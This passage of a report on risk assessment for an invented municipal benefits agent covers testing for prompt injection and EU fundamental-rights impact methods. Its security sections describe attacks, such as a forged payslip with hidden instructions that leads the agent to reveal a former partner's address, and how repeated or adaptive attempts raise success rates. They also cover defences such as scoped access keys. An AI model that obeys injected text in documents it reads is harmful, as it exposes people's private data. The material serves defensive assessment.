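The ranges cover different models, and the two Anthropic rows are for Claude Fable 5.1. None of these results replaces a test of the city's own agent. Khoo and colleagues point out that benchmarks such as AgentDojo do not help developers find the full range of attacks on a specific application.

### Tracing an attack through an agent

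In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera propose a way to test a specific agent. They argue that testing the model alone is not enough, because an agent's security depends on how its model, tools and data interact.

The framework has two phases. In the first, an attacking AI and an evaluating AI test the agent in a closed environment. In the second, the agent is deployed without the attacker, a defending AI protects the weak points found earlier, and the evaluator continues to monitor the agent. Another AI is meant to set policy for the whole system, but Ghosh and colleagues leave it for future work.

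Their main technique is to insert an attack between two components and measure its effect at several later stages. If testers only planted a hostile document and read the final output, they could not tell whether the agent had resisted the attack or its search tool had never found the document. In the city's case, testers could insert hostile text just after the agent reads a payslip, then check the case summary, the decision and the letter.

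Ghosh and colleagues tried this on a research assistant that searches documents and the web and writes reports. They wrote 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. At three stages of each run, they scored the attack's effect from 0 to 1. As the assistant refined its report, the average score for attacks hidden in search results fell from 0.38 to 0.17, so the later stages gave some protection against them. They gave no protection against harmful requests from the user, for which the average score went from 0.42 to 0.44.

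Nineteen of the 22 scenarios succeeded at least once. For a few of the weakest, the researchers added rules to the assistant's instructions telling it not to include unrelated links or phrases. This roughly halved the average score, but each of them still succeeded at least once. In a separate experiment with 2,200 harmful user requests, rules combined with a small model that screens content reduced the success rate from 24.0 to 3.7 per cent.

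The assistant's tools could only search, so the case study cannot show how much damage an agent that controls payments might do. A language model scored most of the attacks, and its scores exactly matched those of human reviewers on 76.8 per cent of a sample of 99 reports. The researchers did not measure whether the rules against links made the assistant less useful. Because they inserted the attacks directly, the scores apply only to attacks that reach the agent.

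### Why a 2 per cent success rate is not a 2 per cent risk

Suppose the software company tells the city that 2 per cent of test attacks on the benefits agent succeeded. The city would be right to enter 2 per cent in its risk register as the probability of harm only if somebody attacked exactly once, with the same skill and knowledge as the testers, and every success caused harm.

Attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker is more likely than not to succeed within 35 attempts and has a 98 per cent chance within 200. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the number of tries distorts results. It examines a study of ways to make chatbots break their rules. The study reported 89 per cent success for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival, but its own method had 392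 tries per request and the rival had one.

Chen and colleagues' results show that this formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. The original attacks succeeded on 2.05 per cent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5. For 64 independent tries, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance of at least one success, but the adaptive attacker reached only 31 per cent. For GPT-5.5, the original rate was 0.49 per cent and the formula gives 27 per cent, but the attacker reached 65 per cent. The estimate can be too high because some tasks resist almost any number of attempts, and too low because on other tasks an attacker learns from each failure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore treats a rate over many attempts as a description of the attacker and the judge as well as the model.

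An average can also hide large differences between scenarios. In Anthropic's first test, an attacker with a 2.05 per cent chance of success on every attempt would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. The actual attacker broke only 18, succeeding on about 4.6 per cent of attempts in those scenarios and never in the other 22. The city would need to know which group its own situation resembles.

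The rate also depends on the attacker's skill. The stronger attacker raised it from 2.05 to 12.80 per cent against the same model and safeguards. It can also be unclear which model the testers attacked. When Anthropic ran the first test without its extra safeguards against injection, a filter for cybersecurity content redirected 95 per cent of the requests to an older model. Few payslips would trigger that filter, so the results may not apply to a benefits office.

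Errors in judging whether an attack succeeded matter most when few attacks succeed. If no attack succeeds but the judge wrongly marks 2 per cent of runs as successes, the reported success rate will be 2 per cent. A judge can also miss real successes, which makes the reported rate too low.

Other factors lower the real risk. Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers more information than they would normally have, including the conversation so far and the exact action to aim for. The researchers call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Anthropic likewise notes that real attackers know less about the system than its test attackers did, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

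*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) makes the same point about detection, which can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the city's software notices one failed attempt in ten and blocks the sender for good. An attacker with a 2 per cent chance per try would then have about a 17 per cent chance of succeeding before being blocked. If the software notices one failure in a hundred, that chance rises to 67 per cent. It will be higher still for an attacker who can return under another name.

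The 2 per cent figure shows that the attack is possible. The city could also use it to compare two versions of the agent, for example to check whether a new safeguard helps, provided that the scenarios, the attacker's skill, the number of tries and the judge stay the same.

The city should also read beyond the provider's summary. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises an earlier Anthropic document for reporting weaker protection against injection under a reassuring headline. The later card describes Fable 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model on an outside benchmark, where attacks succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time within 15 tries. But in the first programming test, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Fable 5.1.

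### Access, motive and reach

The city can estimate how likely an attack is by asking who could get the agent to read hostile text, what they would gain, and how much they could reach through the agent. Ghosh and colleagues similarly recommend considering how easily someone could exploit a weakness, how sensitive the data are, and what the agent can do. The table applies these questions to three invented attackers.

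| Attacker | Access | Motive | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipient hiding a new job | Uploads documents to their own case | Keeping €600 a month | One case |
| Someone looking for a former partner | Has a case, or sends documents in another person's name | An address | One record, with possibly grave consequences |
| A criminal group | Uses stolen identities | Selling personal data | Up to 40,000 records |

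Access also determines how many attempts someone can make. If a recipient can upload one document a month, a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt becomes about a 22 per cent chance of at least one success over a year. Without a limit, the same person could make 200 attempts in an afternoon. The city can reduce the number of attempts by limiting uploads, without changing the agent.

Motive is harder to estimate, and the city may have no record of attacks on agents. But it knows how often people submit forged documents, and its data protection officer may know of earlier attempts to obtain addresses. A broad category such as "likely within a year", with the reasons written down, would reflect the uncertainty better than a percentage copied from a benchmark.

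### How a forged payslip becomes a data leak

A payslip can contain text that an agent mistakes for instructions but that a caseworker would probably find odd and ignore. A forged payslip with a false income figure, however, can deceive a caseworker as easily as an agent.

Suppose a man sends the invented agent a payslip of this kind. The agent looks up his former partner, who also receives the benefit and who moved to get away from him, and includes her new address in its reply. She has sent the city nothing unusual, and she will not know about the disclosure until he finds her. The case summary shown to the caseworker records only that the agent received and checked a payslip.

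Under the GDPR, this is a personal data breach, because a security failure has disclosed her data to someone with no right to them. The agent used its own valid access, so the man did not need to break into the register or steal a password.

Ghosh and colleagues consider the usual scoring system for software vulnerabilities insufficient for agents because a weakness in one component can harm users elsewhere in the system. A technician might rate the payslip reader's weakness as minor, since the reader itself has no access to addresses, but the harm occurs because the agent has that access.

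### Limits outside the model

The city could instruct the agent never to disclose other people's data, but the model would read this rule together with the forged payslip and might follow the payslip's instructions instead. Recognising an attack does not guarantee that a model will resist it. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in the separate detection test.

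Document filters can help, but they also stop harmless documents. In the same study, the best general-purpose model wrongly flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of harmless pages. A small detector trained for the task wrongly flagged between 1.35 and 7.40 per cent, depending on the page format. If payslips gave similar results and each of the 40,000 monthly reviews included one, the small detector would hold up 540 honest cases a month even at its lowest error rate.

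A permission limit works differently because the software that enforces it does not need to interpret the payslip. When a review starts, the city's case system could give the agent a temporary key that opens only that household's records. The forged payslip might still lead the agent to try to look up the former partner, but the register would block the request and could alert a caseworker. The case system has to choose the household from its own schedule, because if the agent could choose, the attacker could make it request a key to another household's records.

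Khoo and colleagues recommend access controls partly because they contain the damage even after an attacker has compromised an agent. In the city's case, the key would cut an attacker's reach from 40,000 records to one household. Nannini and colleagues also want providers to limit an agent's privileges, using controls outside the generative model. They reason that any standard implementing the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for agents with tools must address privileges in the design of the whole system. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, had not reached public consultation as of early 2026.

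Narrow permissions make some legitimate work harder. If a recipient's new partner moves in, the agent needs the partner's income record, and a caseworker has to extend the agent's key to cover it. If caseworkers approve such requests without reading them, an attacker can also use them to gain access to records.

Permissions also cannot prevent harm from actions the agent must be allowed to take. The agent must be able to record income figures, so a forged payslip could still make it record a false one in the sender's own case. Attacks that only change what an agent writes may be the hardest to stop. Against GPT-5.5, Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacker achieved 81 per cent of goals that involved only the agent's answer and 29 per cent of goals that required changing something in another system. To catch false income figures, the city could have separate software compare each payslip with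 the employer's entry in the register and send any mismatch to a caseworker.

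## How the impact on a fundamental right is judged

Tests can measure how often the benefits agent suspends a payment by mistake or reveals someone's address, but whether the city has violated anyone's rights depends on what the law allows and on the city's reasons.

### Harm, interference and violation

An interference is a limitation of a right, and a violation is an interference that the law does not justify. The agent interferes with recipients' right to data protection whenever it looks up their income, but the city is allowed to do this to check who qualifies for the benefit. Harm includes damage to rights, so every violation counts as a harm. Violations and measurable damage, such as lost income or illness, can each occur without the other. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

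| | The city violates a right | The city violates no right |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable damage | The agent counts a payslip twice, and a family cannot pay the rent | The agent gives fair notice and stops paying someone who now earns too much, and that person falls behind with the rent |
| No measurable damage | The agent reads every recipient's medical file, which it does not need | The agent looks up recipients' incomes, as the law allows |

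When the agent reads the medical files, nobody loses money and most recipients never find out, but the city has still used sensitive data it did not need. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, likewise recognises that a breach of a right need not cause harm in this narrower sense. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2023, when it ruled that a person is entitled to compensation for a breach of the GDPR only if they have suffered damage.

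Damage can also occur without a violation of a fundamental right. An assessor who counted only lost euros would therefore treat a fair and correct suspension as a failure.

### The proportionality test

Under Article 52 of the EU Charter, a limitation of a right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and be proportionate. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) divides proportionality into four questions: whether the goal is legitimate, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether the measure is necessary, and whether its benefits outweigh the harm to the right.

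The recipient in hospital loses the payment for not answering a letter. A city rule allows this, so the suspension has a basis in law if national law permits such a rule. Paying only people who qualify is a legitimate goal. Suspending payments helps to some extent, since some people who do not answer have moved away or found work. But the suspension is probably not necessary, because the city could phone, send a second letter and wait 14 days. If the person no longer qualified, the wait would cost about €280 of a €600 monthly payment, which the city could reclaim. If the suspension is unnecessary, it is disproportionate, and there is no need to weigh the savings against the patient's loss.

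The payslip error fails even earlier. The city's own rules entitle the family to the money, so the suspension has no basis in law.

The city also has to justify letting the agent suspend payments alone. If the confirmation configuration saved nearly as much money and caused fewer wrongful suspensions, the city would struggle to show that the automatic one was necessary. Confirmation would reduce wrongful suspensions only if caseworkers stopped the agent's errors, which the experiments on human approval leave in doubt.

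The test is not the same for every right. The law allows no exceptions to the ban on torture. Treating people differently because of their ethnic origin is also much harder to justify legally than a neutral rule that affects one group more than others.

### Gravity, reach and repair

Two suspensions can both violate a right but differ greatly in severity. The usual way of judging severity comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, severity depends on how grave an effect is, how many people it reaches and how hard it is to put right. A company that cannot address every effect at once should start with the most severe and with those that delay would make irreparable.

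Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, traces the assessment of AI systems back to these principles. An impact can rate high on one of the three components and low on another. A missed payment is grave for a family without savings, but the city can repay the money within a day. A letter that reveals a woman's new address to a violent former partner affects very few people, but the city cannot undo the disclosure.

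If severity depends partly on how many people are affected, a disaster for one person can look mild. In the 2024 article, Mantelero instead combines the number of people with probability to give the likelihood, and gravity with the difficulty of repair to give the severity. A grave and irreparable harm to one person therefore remains severe.

### Mantelero's method

Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, wrote the 2026 note for the European Commission's research directorate. It advises scientists who want EU money for projects that use AI, and it is not official EU guidance. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, assessors rate each right separately as low, medium, high or very high and do not turn the result into a number. Together with the more detailed account in the 2024 article, this gives the following steps:

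1. Describe the system, the setting and the people it affects.
2. Identify the rights at stake. An annex to the note has examples of effects on rights from 35 articles of the Charter.
3. For one right, rate the probability of an adverse effect and the number of people it could reach. A table combines the two ratings into a level of likelihood.
4. Rate the gravity of the effect and the difficulty of repairing it. A second table combines these into a level of severity.
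5. Combine likelihood and severity into one level for that right, then repeat steps 3 to 5 for the others.
6. Choose safeguards and rate each right again to find the residual risk.
7. Only then weigh the rights against each other and against other interests, using the proportionality test.

The method rates each right separately and does not average the ratings, so a low rating for data protection cannot offset a very high one for effective remedy. Separate ratings also address a weakness that Mantelero sees in data protection assessments. These are supposed to consider all rights, but in practice assessors describe effects on other rights in data protection terms and pay them little attention.

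In October 2026, the Catalan Data Protection Authority released free desktop software based on a version of this method. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), users describe the system, select the affected rights and give each right four ratings. They then enter safeguards, and the program recalculates the residual risk and produces a report. It runs on the user's computer without remote connections. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters, so a city that rated everything as low would get a report showing low risk.

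Mantelero also led the group behind the Catalan model, so the model's similarity to the Commission note is not independent support for the method. APDCAT's *Model RIA* reports that the group applied the model to four real cases. The Polytechnic University of Turin, where Mantelero works, concludes from these cases that assessors can do without a long checklist. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the non-profit law organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, also considers it dangerous to reduce the assessment to a simple checklist. The four cases suggest that organisations can use the model, but they do not show that its ratings are correct.

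### Rating a wrongful suspension

Suppose the city plans to use the automatic configuration. The agent made no wrongful suspensions in 6,000 independent test runs, but there could still be up to 240 a year, affecting 0.6 per cent of the 40,000 recipients if each involved a different person. All suspension letters use one template, which mentions only "a change in your circumstances" and does not explain how to object. To keep the example simple, the city replaces Mantelero's tables with the cautious rule of taking the higher level whenever two differ.

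| Right | Probability | People reached | Gravity | Difficulty of repair | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | Medium | Low | High | High | High |
| Non-discrimination | Medium | Medium | High | High | High (provisional) |
| Data protection | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Effective remedy | Very high | Very high | High | Medium | Very high |

**Social assistance.** The probability is medium because the trial found no wrongful suspensions but cannot rule them out. Few recipients would lose money, but those who did could be unable to buy food or pay the rent. The city can easily repay €600, but the harm is hard to repair if the family has already lost its flat. Article 34 of the Charter refers to national law for the details of this right, so the assessor also has to read the benefit rules.

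The probability and reach ratings for the right to non-discrimination are guesses, because nobody has yet tested whether the agent treats groups differently. If it does, the fault could affect a large part of one group. It would also be difficult to repair, because recipients see only their own letters and cannot tell that others got better treatment.

The agent has recorded a false income, which affects data protection because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. A caseworker can correct the figure in minutes. The gravity is only medium because the lost payment already counts under social assistance, and including it here would count the same damage twice. The forged payslip that reveals a former partner's address is a separate scenario, rated very high for both gravity and difficulty of repair.

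**Effective remedy.** None of the letters give reasons, so the fault also affects people whose suspension is correct. They do not know what to dispute, and the deadline may pass before they find out. The city can send new letters and extend the deadlines, which takes some work but is feasible. This right has the highest rating, but the fault is probably the easiest to fix, because the city only has to rewrite one template before the agent starts.

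The rating for people reached depends on which group the assessor measures them against. The bad letter reaches everyone whose payment the agent suspends, but they may be only a small share of all the people who receive payments. For the right to an effective remedy, the people with suspended payments are the more sensible group to use, since they are the ones who need to object.

Probability is ambiguous too. With 240 wrongful suspensions a year, somebody will almost certainly suffer one, but any given recipient has only a 0.6 per cent chance. An assessor should record which of these probabilities a rating refers to.

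### What tests can contribute

Tests with paired applications can replace the guesses about non-discrimination. Suppose testers write 1,000 pairs of applications, identical except that one applicant is a national and the other a foreigner, and run all 2,000 through the agent. The agent asks 90 foreigners and 60 nationals for extra evidence. It asks both applicants in 40 pairs, only the foreigner in 50 and only the national in 20.

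An agent can respond differently to identical input, so some pairs would differ even if nationality had no effect. In that case, the 70 pairs with different results should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 such tests.

This shows that nationality affects what the agent does, but not that the difference is unlawful. If only legal residents can receive the benefit, the agent may have good reason to ask foreigners for a residence permit. The city would find it much harder to justify asking them for three more payslips. Somebody with legal knowledge therefore has to read the requests.

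The test can also miss discrimination. Real foreign applicants may have payslips in other languages, which the agent misreads, but the invented pairs have identical payslips. To find this kind of disadvantage, the city has to compare rates of wrongful suspension across groups in real cases.

Tests and records can inform several other ratings. Testers can count letters with a wrong deadline, and repeated runs help estimate the probability of a wrongful suspension. The city's records show how many people receive a given letter. The city could also send test complaints to its own office and time the correction to find out how hard a mistake is to repair.

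Gravity depends much more on judgement. Recipients probably know better than engineers what it means to go a month without €600, so the city should ask them. Lawyers have to decide whether a letter gives enough reasons and whether the appeal offers a real chance of changing the decision. Those questions would remain even if the agent sent every letter correctly in a test.

### A score for each right

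In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues propose FRIAct, which also keeps the rights separate but gives each a number. FRIAct combines a questionnaire about the system with a matrix of effects on rights.

The questionnaire covers matters such as data quality, transparency and human oversight. Most answers get a risk level from 1 to 10, and the average describes the system as a whole. Some answers stop the assessment until the organisation changes the system, for example that the AI decides alone and nobody can override it. This answer would not apply to the benefits agent in the automatic configuration, because caseworkers can reverse its suspensions.

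In the matrix, the assessor rates three things for each right from 1 to 10: the intensity of the harm in the worst case, the effort needed to put it right, and its likelihood. The average of intensity and effort gives the severity, which is multiplied by likelihood for a result of up to 100. This result makes up 70 per cent of the final score, and the questionnaire makes up the other 30 per cent. A system that scores below 50 passes. One that scores 50 or more needs safeguards or monitoring, and one that scores 75 or more cannot go ahead as planned. Cosentini and colleagues call the weights and thresholds arbitrary and treat them as a starting point.

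LoanLens, a fictional chatbot that helps bank staff decide on loans, illustrates the method. For human dignity, a wrongful refusal gets the maximum intensity of 10, with 2 for effort and 1 for likelihood. The matrix result is (10 + 2) ÷ 2 × 1, or 6. The questionnaire result is 31 out of 100, so the final score is 0.3 × 31 + 0.7 × 6, or 13.5. Before deployment, the nine rights assessed score between 12.1 and 13.5, far below the threshold.

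These low scores depend heavily on human oversight. Cosentini and colleagues use it to justify giving all nine rights the same low ratings for effort and likelihood, and it also lowers the questionnaire result. If bank staff approved the chatbot's suggestions as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, all three reductions would be too large. The lowest likelihood rating is also hard to reconcile with the rule that lets the credit-scoring model launch with only 80 per cent accuracy.

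The choice of rights is a larger problem. The example includes the right to marry and the rights of the elderly, but omits the rights to social assistance, non-discrimination, data protection and an effective remedy. Yet Cosentini and colleagues name foreigners, women and people with disabilities as groups that might suffer from bias. If the city made the same choice, it would leave those four rights out of its assessment.

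The answers that stop the assessment may be the most useful part of FRIAct, because good results elsewhere cannot cancel them out.

### Filtering out what seems irrelevant

An organisation with dozens of AI systems may not have time to examine every right in detail. *HH4AI* (Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a series of filters. A description of the system determines which checklist questions apply, and the answers determine which topics go on to a detailed assessment.

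The responsible people within the organisation examine concrete scenarios. For each one, they consider the effect on individuals and society, how much effort it would take to reverse, and how long it would last. They then classify the scenario as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant, and propose remedies if it is relevant or partially relevant.

An early mistake can permanently remove a topic from the assessment. In the paper's fictional example, a hospital uses a chatbot to collect information from patients and write reports for medical staff. The chatbot uses large language models, but the assessors record that it does not rely on generative AI and leave out the related requirements. They also drop data governance after the checklist stage because policies are in place, although the system handles health data.

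The same could happen in the benefits office. If the IT department confirmed that the city had a data protection policy, perhaps nobody would examine the forged payslip that reveals an address. To reduce this risk, the city could have someone outside the department review a few of the excluded topics each time.

### Scenarios that promote or demote rights

Most of these methods assess only harm, but an agent can also help people exercise their rights, for example by paying new applicants within a day instead of a month. Ferrigno and colleagues record both kinds of effect. In their method, a scenario promotes a right if it helps to realise that right and demotes it if it prevents its realisation.

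One example is an AI system that allocates university scholarships. In one version, students have to consent and the system stores little data, which promotes privacy, non-discrimination and dignity. In another, the system does not ask for consent and selects students with low incomes, which promotes social assistance but demotes privacy. A third version selects students by academic performance, which promotes merit but also demotes privacy. Describing the scenarios in this way shows which design choice affects which right.

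The assessor then ranks the rights separately for each scenario, so health may come before data protection when someone's life is in danger. New facts can overturn the conclusions. For example, if the city found that the benefits agent disadvantaged foreigners, its justification for using the agent might no longer hold.

Up to this point, the approach is compatible with rating each right separately. But Ferrigno and colleagues end with a formula that combines effects across rights. Each right's weight is the number of ranked rights divided by that right's position in the ranking. The formula adds the weights of the rights that the scenario gives effect to and subtracts the weights of those it demotes.

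Suppose the benefits agent approves applications quickly but gives no reasons when it refuses one. The city ranks social assistance first and effective remedy second, so their weights are 2 ÷ 1 = 2 and 2 ÷ 2 = 1. Subtracting the harm to effective remedy from the gain for social assistance gives 2 − 1 = 1, a net gain, even though rejected applicants cannot challenge the decision properly. Mantelero's method does not let a gain for one right offset harm to another when the assessor rates the rights. The weights are also hard to defend, since ranking one right above another does not mean it matters exactly twice as much.

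### Do assessors agree?

A rating is not very useful if another competent assessor would have given a different one. There is little evidence on whether assessors using any of these methods would agree. Mantelero's 2024 article reports feedback from experts, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of independent ratings. Cosentini and colleagues and Ceravolo and colleagues each demonstrate their method on one fictional system, and Ferrigno and colleagues have not yet developed their conceptual framework into a working tool.

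Assessors using the same fixed levels and forms could still easily differ on the benefits agent. One might measure reach against all recipients and another against only those with suspended payments. They might also disagree about whether to count the lost €600 under data protection as well as social assistance.

The city could ask two people to rate the four rights independently, each giving four ratings per right, or 16 in total. If both used the four levels equally often, they would agree on about four ratings by chance. If they agreed on ten, that would be six more than expected by chance, or half of the possible 12. Sixteen ratings are too few for a precise result, but the six disagreements would show the city which definitions it needs to clarify.

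Assessors could agree on a rating and still be wrong. Two engineers with good salaries, for example, might both consider a missed benefit payment minor, so at least one assessor should have lived on the benefit.

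## Combining likelihood and severity

Once the city has a likelihood and a severity for each scenario, it has to decide which scenarios to deal with first. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but contains no formula for combining them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no method for calculating risk in the European Commission's original impact assessment or its later guidelines either. The result matters because a provider can use it to argue that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, and the Commission has to compare risks before it adds new uses to the list.

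The definition comes from engineering, and some legal scholars doubt that anyone can put a number on harm to a fundamental right.

### Can harm to a right have a number?

Gasiola and colleagues attribute to the legal scholars Yeung and Bygrave the view that fundamental rights are moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. They only sketch the objection that follows from this view, but it seems to need four premises:

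1. A fundamental right is a boundary on how others may treat a person, not an amount of something valuable.
2. A risk score turns harm to a right into an amount, because it multiplies the harm by a probability and may add it to other harms.
3. Amounts can offset each other, so a low probability or a gain for somebody else can cancel out a serious harm.
4. A boundary stays where it is even if people rarely cross it or profit from crossing it.

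If all four are true, an action can receive an acceptable score even though it violates a right. Suppose the invented benefits agent saves the city €2 million a year but reveals one woman's address to a violent former partner. On this view, no saving could make the disclosure acceptable, so it makes no sense to subtract the harm from the saving.

Some methods let gains offset harms, including the formula Ferrigno and colleagues use to combine effects across rights. But the premise that the boundary is fixed is harder to defend, because most rights are subject to the proportionality test, which weighs benefits against harm.

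Gasiola and colleagues reply that regulators must rank risks unless they treat every AI system alike. They add that courts already judge how serious an interference with a right is, and sometimes put a monetary value on it. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. Money is a poor measure of harm to freedom of expression or the rule of law, and the Commission itself said that it could not express effects on rights in money. But an assessor can still rank harms by severity, which Gasiola and colleagues think is enough to make rights compatible with risk assessment.

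This answers the claim that harms to rights cannot be compared, but it does not justify multiplying their severity by their likelihood. Rating a missed payment "high" and a revealed address "very high" puts the two harms in order of severity, but it does not define what one per cent of "very high" is. Gasiola and colleagues suggest using many court decisions to infer how much weight courts give to different rights, much as economists infer what people value from their choices. That would require many consistent judgments on similar cases, which are unlikely to exist for a system as new as the benefits agent.

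### The probability of what?

Even when people agree on severity, the probability can vary widely depending on how the event is defined. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a 40 per cent chance of rain. It could mean that it rained at some point on 40 per cent of similar days, or that it will rain for about 40 per cent of today, in which case some rain is nearly certain.

Suppose the benefits agent wrongly suspends a payment in 0.05 per cent of its reviews, or 240 times a year, which is the highest rate that 6,000 clean test runs would allow. If errors are independent and the agent does the same number of reviews every day, the same fault gives all of these probabilities:

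| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given review ends in a wrongful suspension | 0.05% |
| A given recipient suffers at least one in a year | 0.6% |
| A given recipient suffers at least one in five years | 3% |
| At least one happens somewhere in the city on a given day | 48% |
| At least one happens somewhere in the city in a year | Almost 100% |

The yearly figure for a recipient is 1 − 0.9995¹², because the agent reviews each person 12 times.

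The AI Act's definition of risk does not specify which event's probability to use. The probability per review is useful for comparing two versions of the agent, but it makes the fault look negligible. The probability of at least one case in a year is almost useless, since it is close to 100 per cent for nearly any fault in a system this large. The city would do better to decide whether to launch the agent using the expected number of cases together with each recipient's yearly chance of being affected.

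Even the yearly chance is an average across all recipients. If all 240 errors affected the 2,000 recipients who have two employers, each of them would have about an 11 per cent chance of a wrongful suspension in a year, and the other recipients would have none.

### Three readings of "combination"

Gasiola and colleagues discuss three ways of combining probability and severity.

**Expected risk** is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, added up over all the harms. The table does this for three invented scenarios, using the expected number of cases a year and an invented severity scale.

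| Scenario | Cases a year | Severity | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment arrives a day late | 12,000 | 0.1 | 1,200 |
| The agent wrongly suspends a payment | 240 | 10 | 2,400 |
| The agent reveals an address to a violent former partner | 0.05 (one in 20 years) | 1,000 | 50 |

The revealed address ranks last, far behind the late payments. Gasiola and colleagues regard this as a weakness of expected risk, which can make an extreme harm look minor because it is improbable. For the address to score as high as the wrongful suspensions, its severity would have to be 48,000, or 4,800 times that of a missed payment. Somebody at the city would have to choose that ratio, and the objection about rights applies fully to that choice.

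In **balancing**, regulators also weigh benefits and costs. They start with the expected risk of the unregulated system and the benefits of its purpose, then consider how much a rule would reduce the risk and what it would cost providers, deployers and the regulators themselves. Gasiola and colleagues believe the AI Act aims for the lightest regulation that reduces the risk to an acceptable level. This helps explain why the Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons, which are better purposes for the same interference.

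For the city, balancing would mean comparing the harm that caseworkers prevent by confirming actions with the time it takes them. But two of the four quantities are expected risks, so balancing needs the same ratio between a missed payment and a revealed address. It also lets a large enough benefit outweigh a harm, unless the harm damages the core of a right, which Gasiola and colleagues always treat as decisive.

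**Severity first** means ranking harms by severity, setting a threshold, and estimating probability only for harms above it. With a threshold of 5, the city would drop the late payments and examine the other two scenarios, including the revealed address. If the city started with a probability threshold instead, it would drop the revealed address and keep the late payments.

Gasiola and colleagues think the AI Act implies this approach, and recommend combining it with balancing. With some exceptions, the Act bans the police from using live biometric identification in public places, regardless of how likely harm is in a given case. The list of high-risk uses also seems to reflect severity, and a provider can argue only afterwards that its own system poses little risk. The ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities fits this approach less well, because it applies only if significant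 harm results or is reasonably likely. Gasiola and colleagues interpret that probability test as a second step.

Assessing severity first can also exclude small harms before anyone adds them up. Gasiola and colleagues mention social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly but do serious damage together. The city could avoid this by assessing what happens to a person over a year, since eight late payments in that time could make someone lose their flat, even if each one alone is only a nuisance.

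### Risk hacking

With so many defensible choices, an organisation can pick the ones that make its system look safe. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and warn that it could lead providers and deployers to put systems in too low a risk class. They do not document a case of it, but a lower class means fewer obligations, which gives organisations a clear incentive. Regulators may instead have an incentive to choose an interpretation that brings more systems under supervision.

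One of their examples concerns harms that nobody has observed yet. A provider could take the observed frequency as the probability, so no cases would mean no risk. Statisticians have other options. A Bayesian estimate starts with an assumption about how likely each possible rate is and adjusts it as data come in. A cautious assessor could also use the upper limit that the data allow. For the benefits agent, these methods would give very different numbers of wrongful suspensions a year:

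| Method | After 300 clean runs | After 6,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian average, if every rate was equally likely at the start | About 1,600 | 80 |
| Upper limit at 95 per cent confidence | 4,800 | 240 |

A provider that uses the observed frequency gains nothing from the extra 5,700 runs and might lose its perfect result. If it uses the upper limit instead, more testing lowers the estimate as long as the agent performs well. A regulator that required the upper limit would therefore reward testing, but it would also overestimate the risk of many safe systems and burden small companies that can't afford thousands of runs.

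Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations. In the city's case, the software company would have to report the rate per review, the yearly chance per recipient and the expected number of cases, rather than the 0.05 per cent alone.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid explicit probabilities by using a risk matrix, a grid with levels of likelihood on one axis and levels of severity on the other. Khoo and colleagues' scores from 1 to 5 work similarly. A matrix is quick to fill in and easy to explain, and it does not require precise data. But it has several faults, as a simple example with financial losses shows.

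Suppose likelihood level 4 means 100 to 1,000 cases a year and level 5 means 1,000 to 10,000. Severity level 2 means a loss of €10 to €100 per case, and level 3 means €100 to €1,000. The city multiplies the two levels.

| Fault | Cases a year | Loss per case | Matrix score | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | €110 | 4 × 3 = 12 | €12,100 |
| B | 900 | €900 | 4 × 3 = 12 | €810,000 |
| C | 9,000 | €90 | 5 × 2 = 10 | €810,000 |

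Faults A and B get the same score, although B costs 67 times as much. Fault C costs as much as B but scores lower than A, so a city that worked down the list would fix A, the cheapest fault, before C, one of the two most expensive.

Small differences can also have too large an effect on the score. A fault with 99 cases a year would be at level 3 for likelihood, while one with 101 would be at level 4. An assessor can exploit this by splitting one scenario into several. The 240 wrongful suspensions are at level 4 for likelihood and, at €600 each, level 3 for severity, so they score 12 (4 × 3). If the assessor instead lists three causes separately, with 80 cases each, every entry falls to level 3 for likelihood and scores 9. With a cut-off of 10, all three would be left out of the register.

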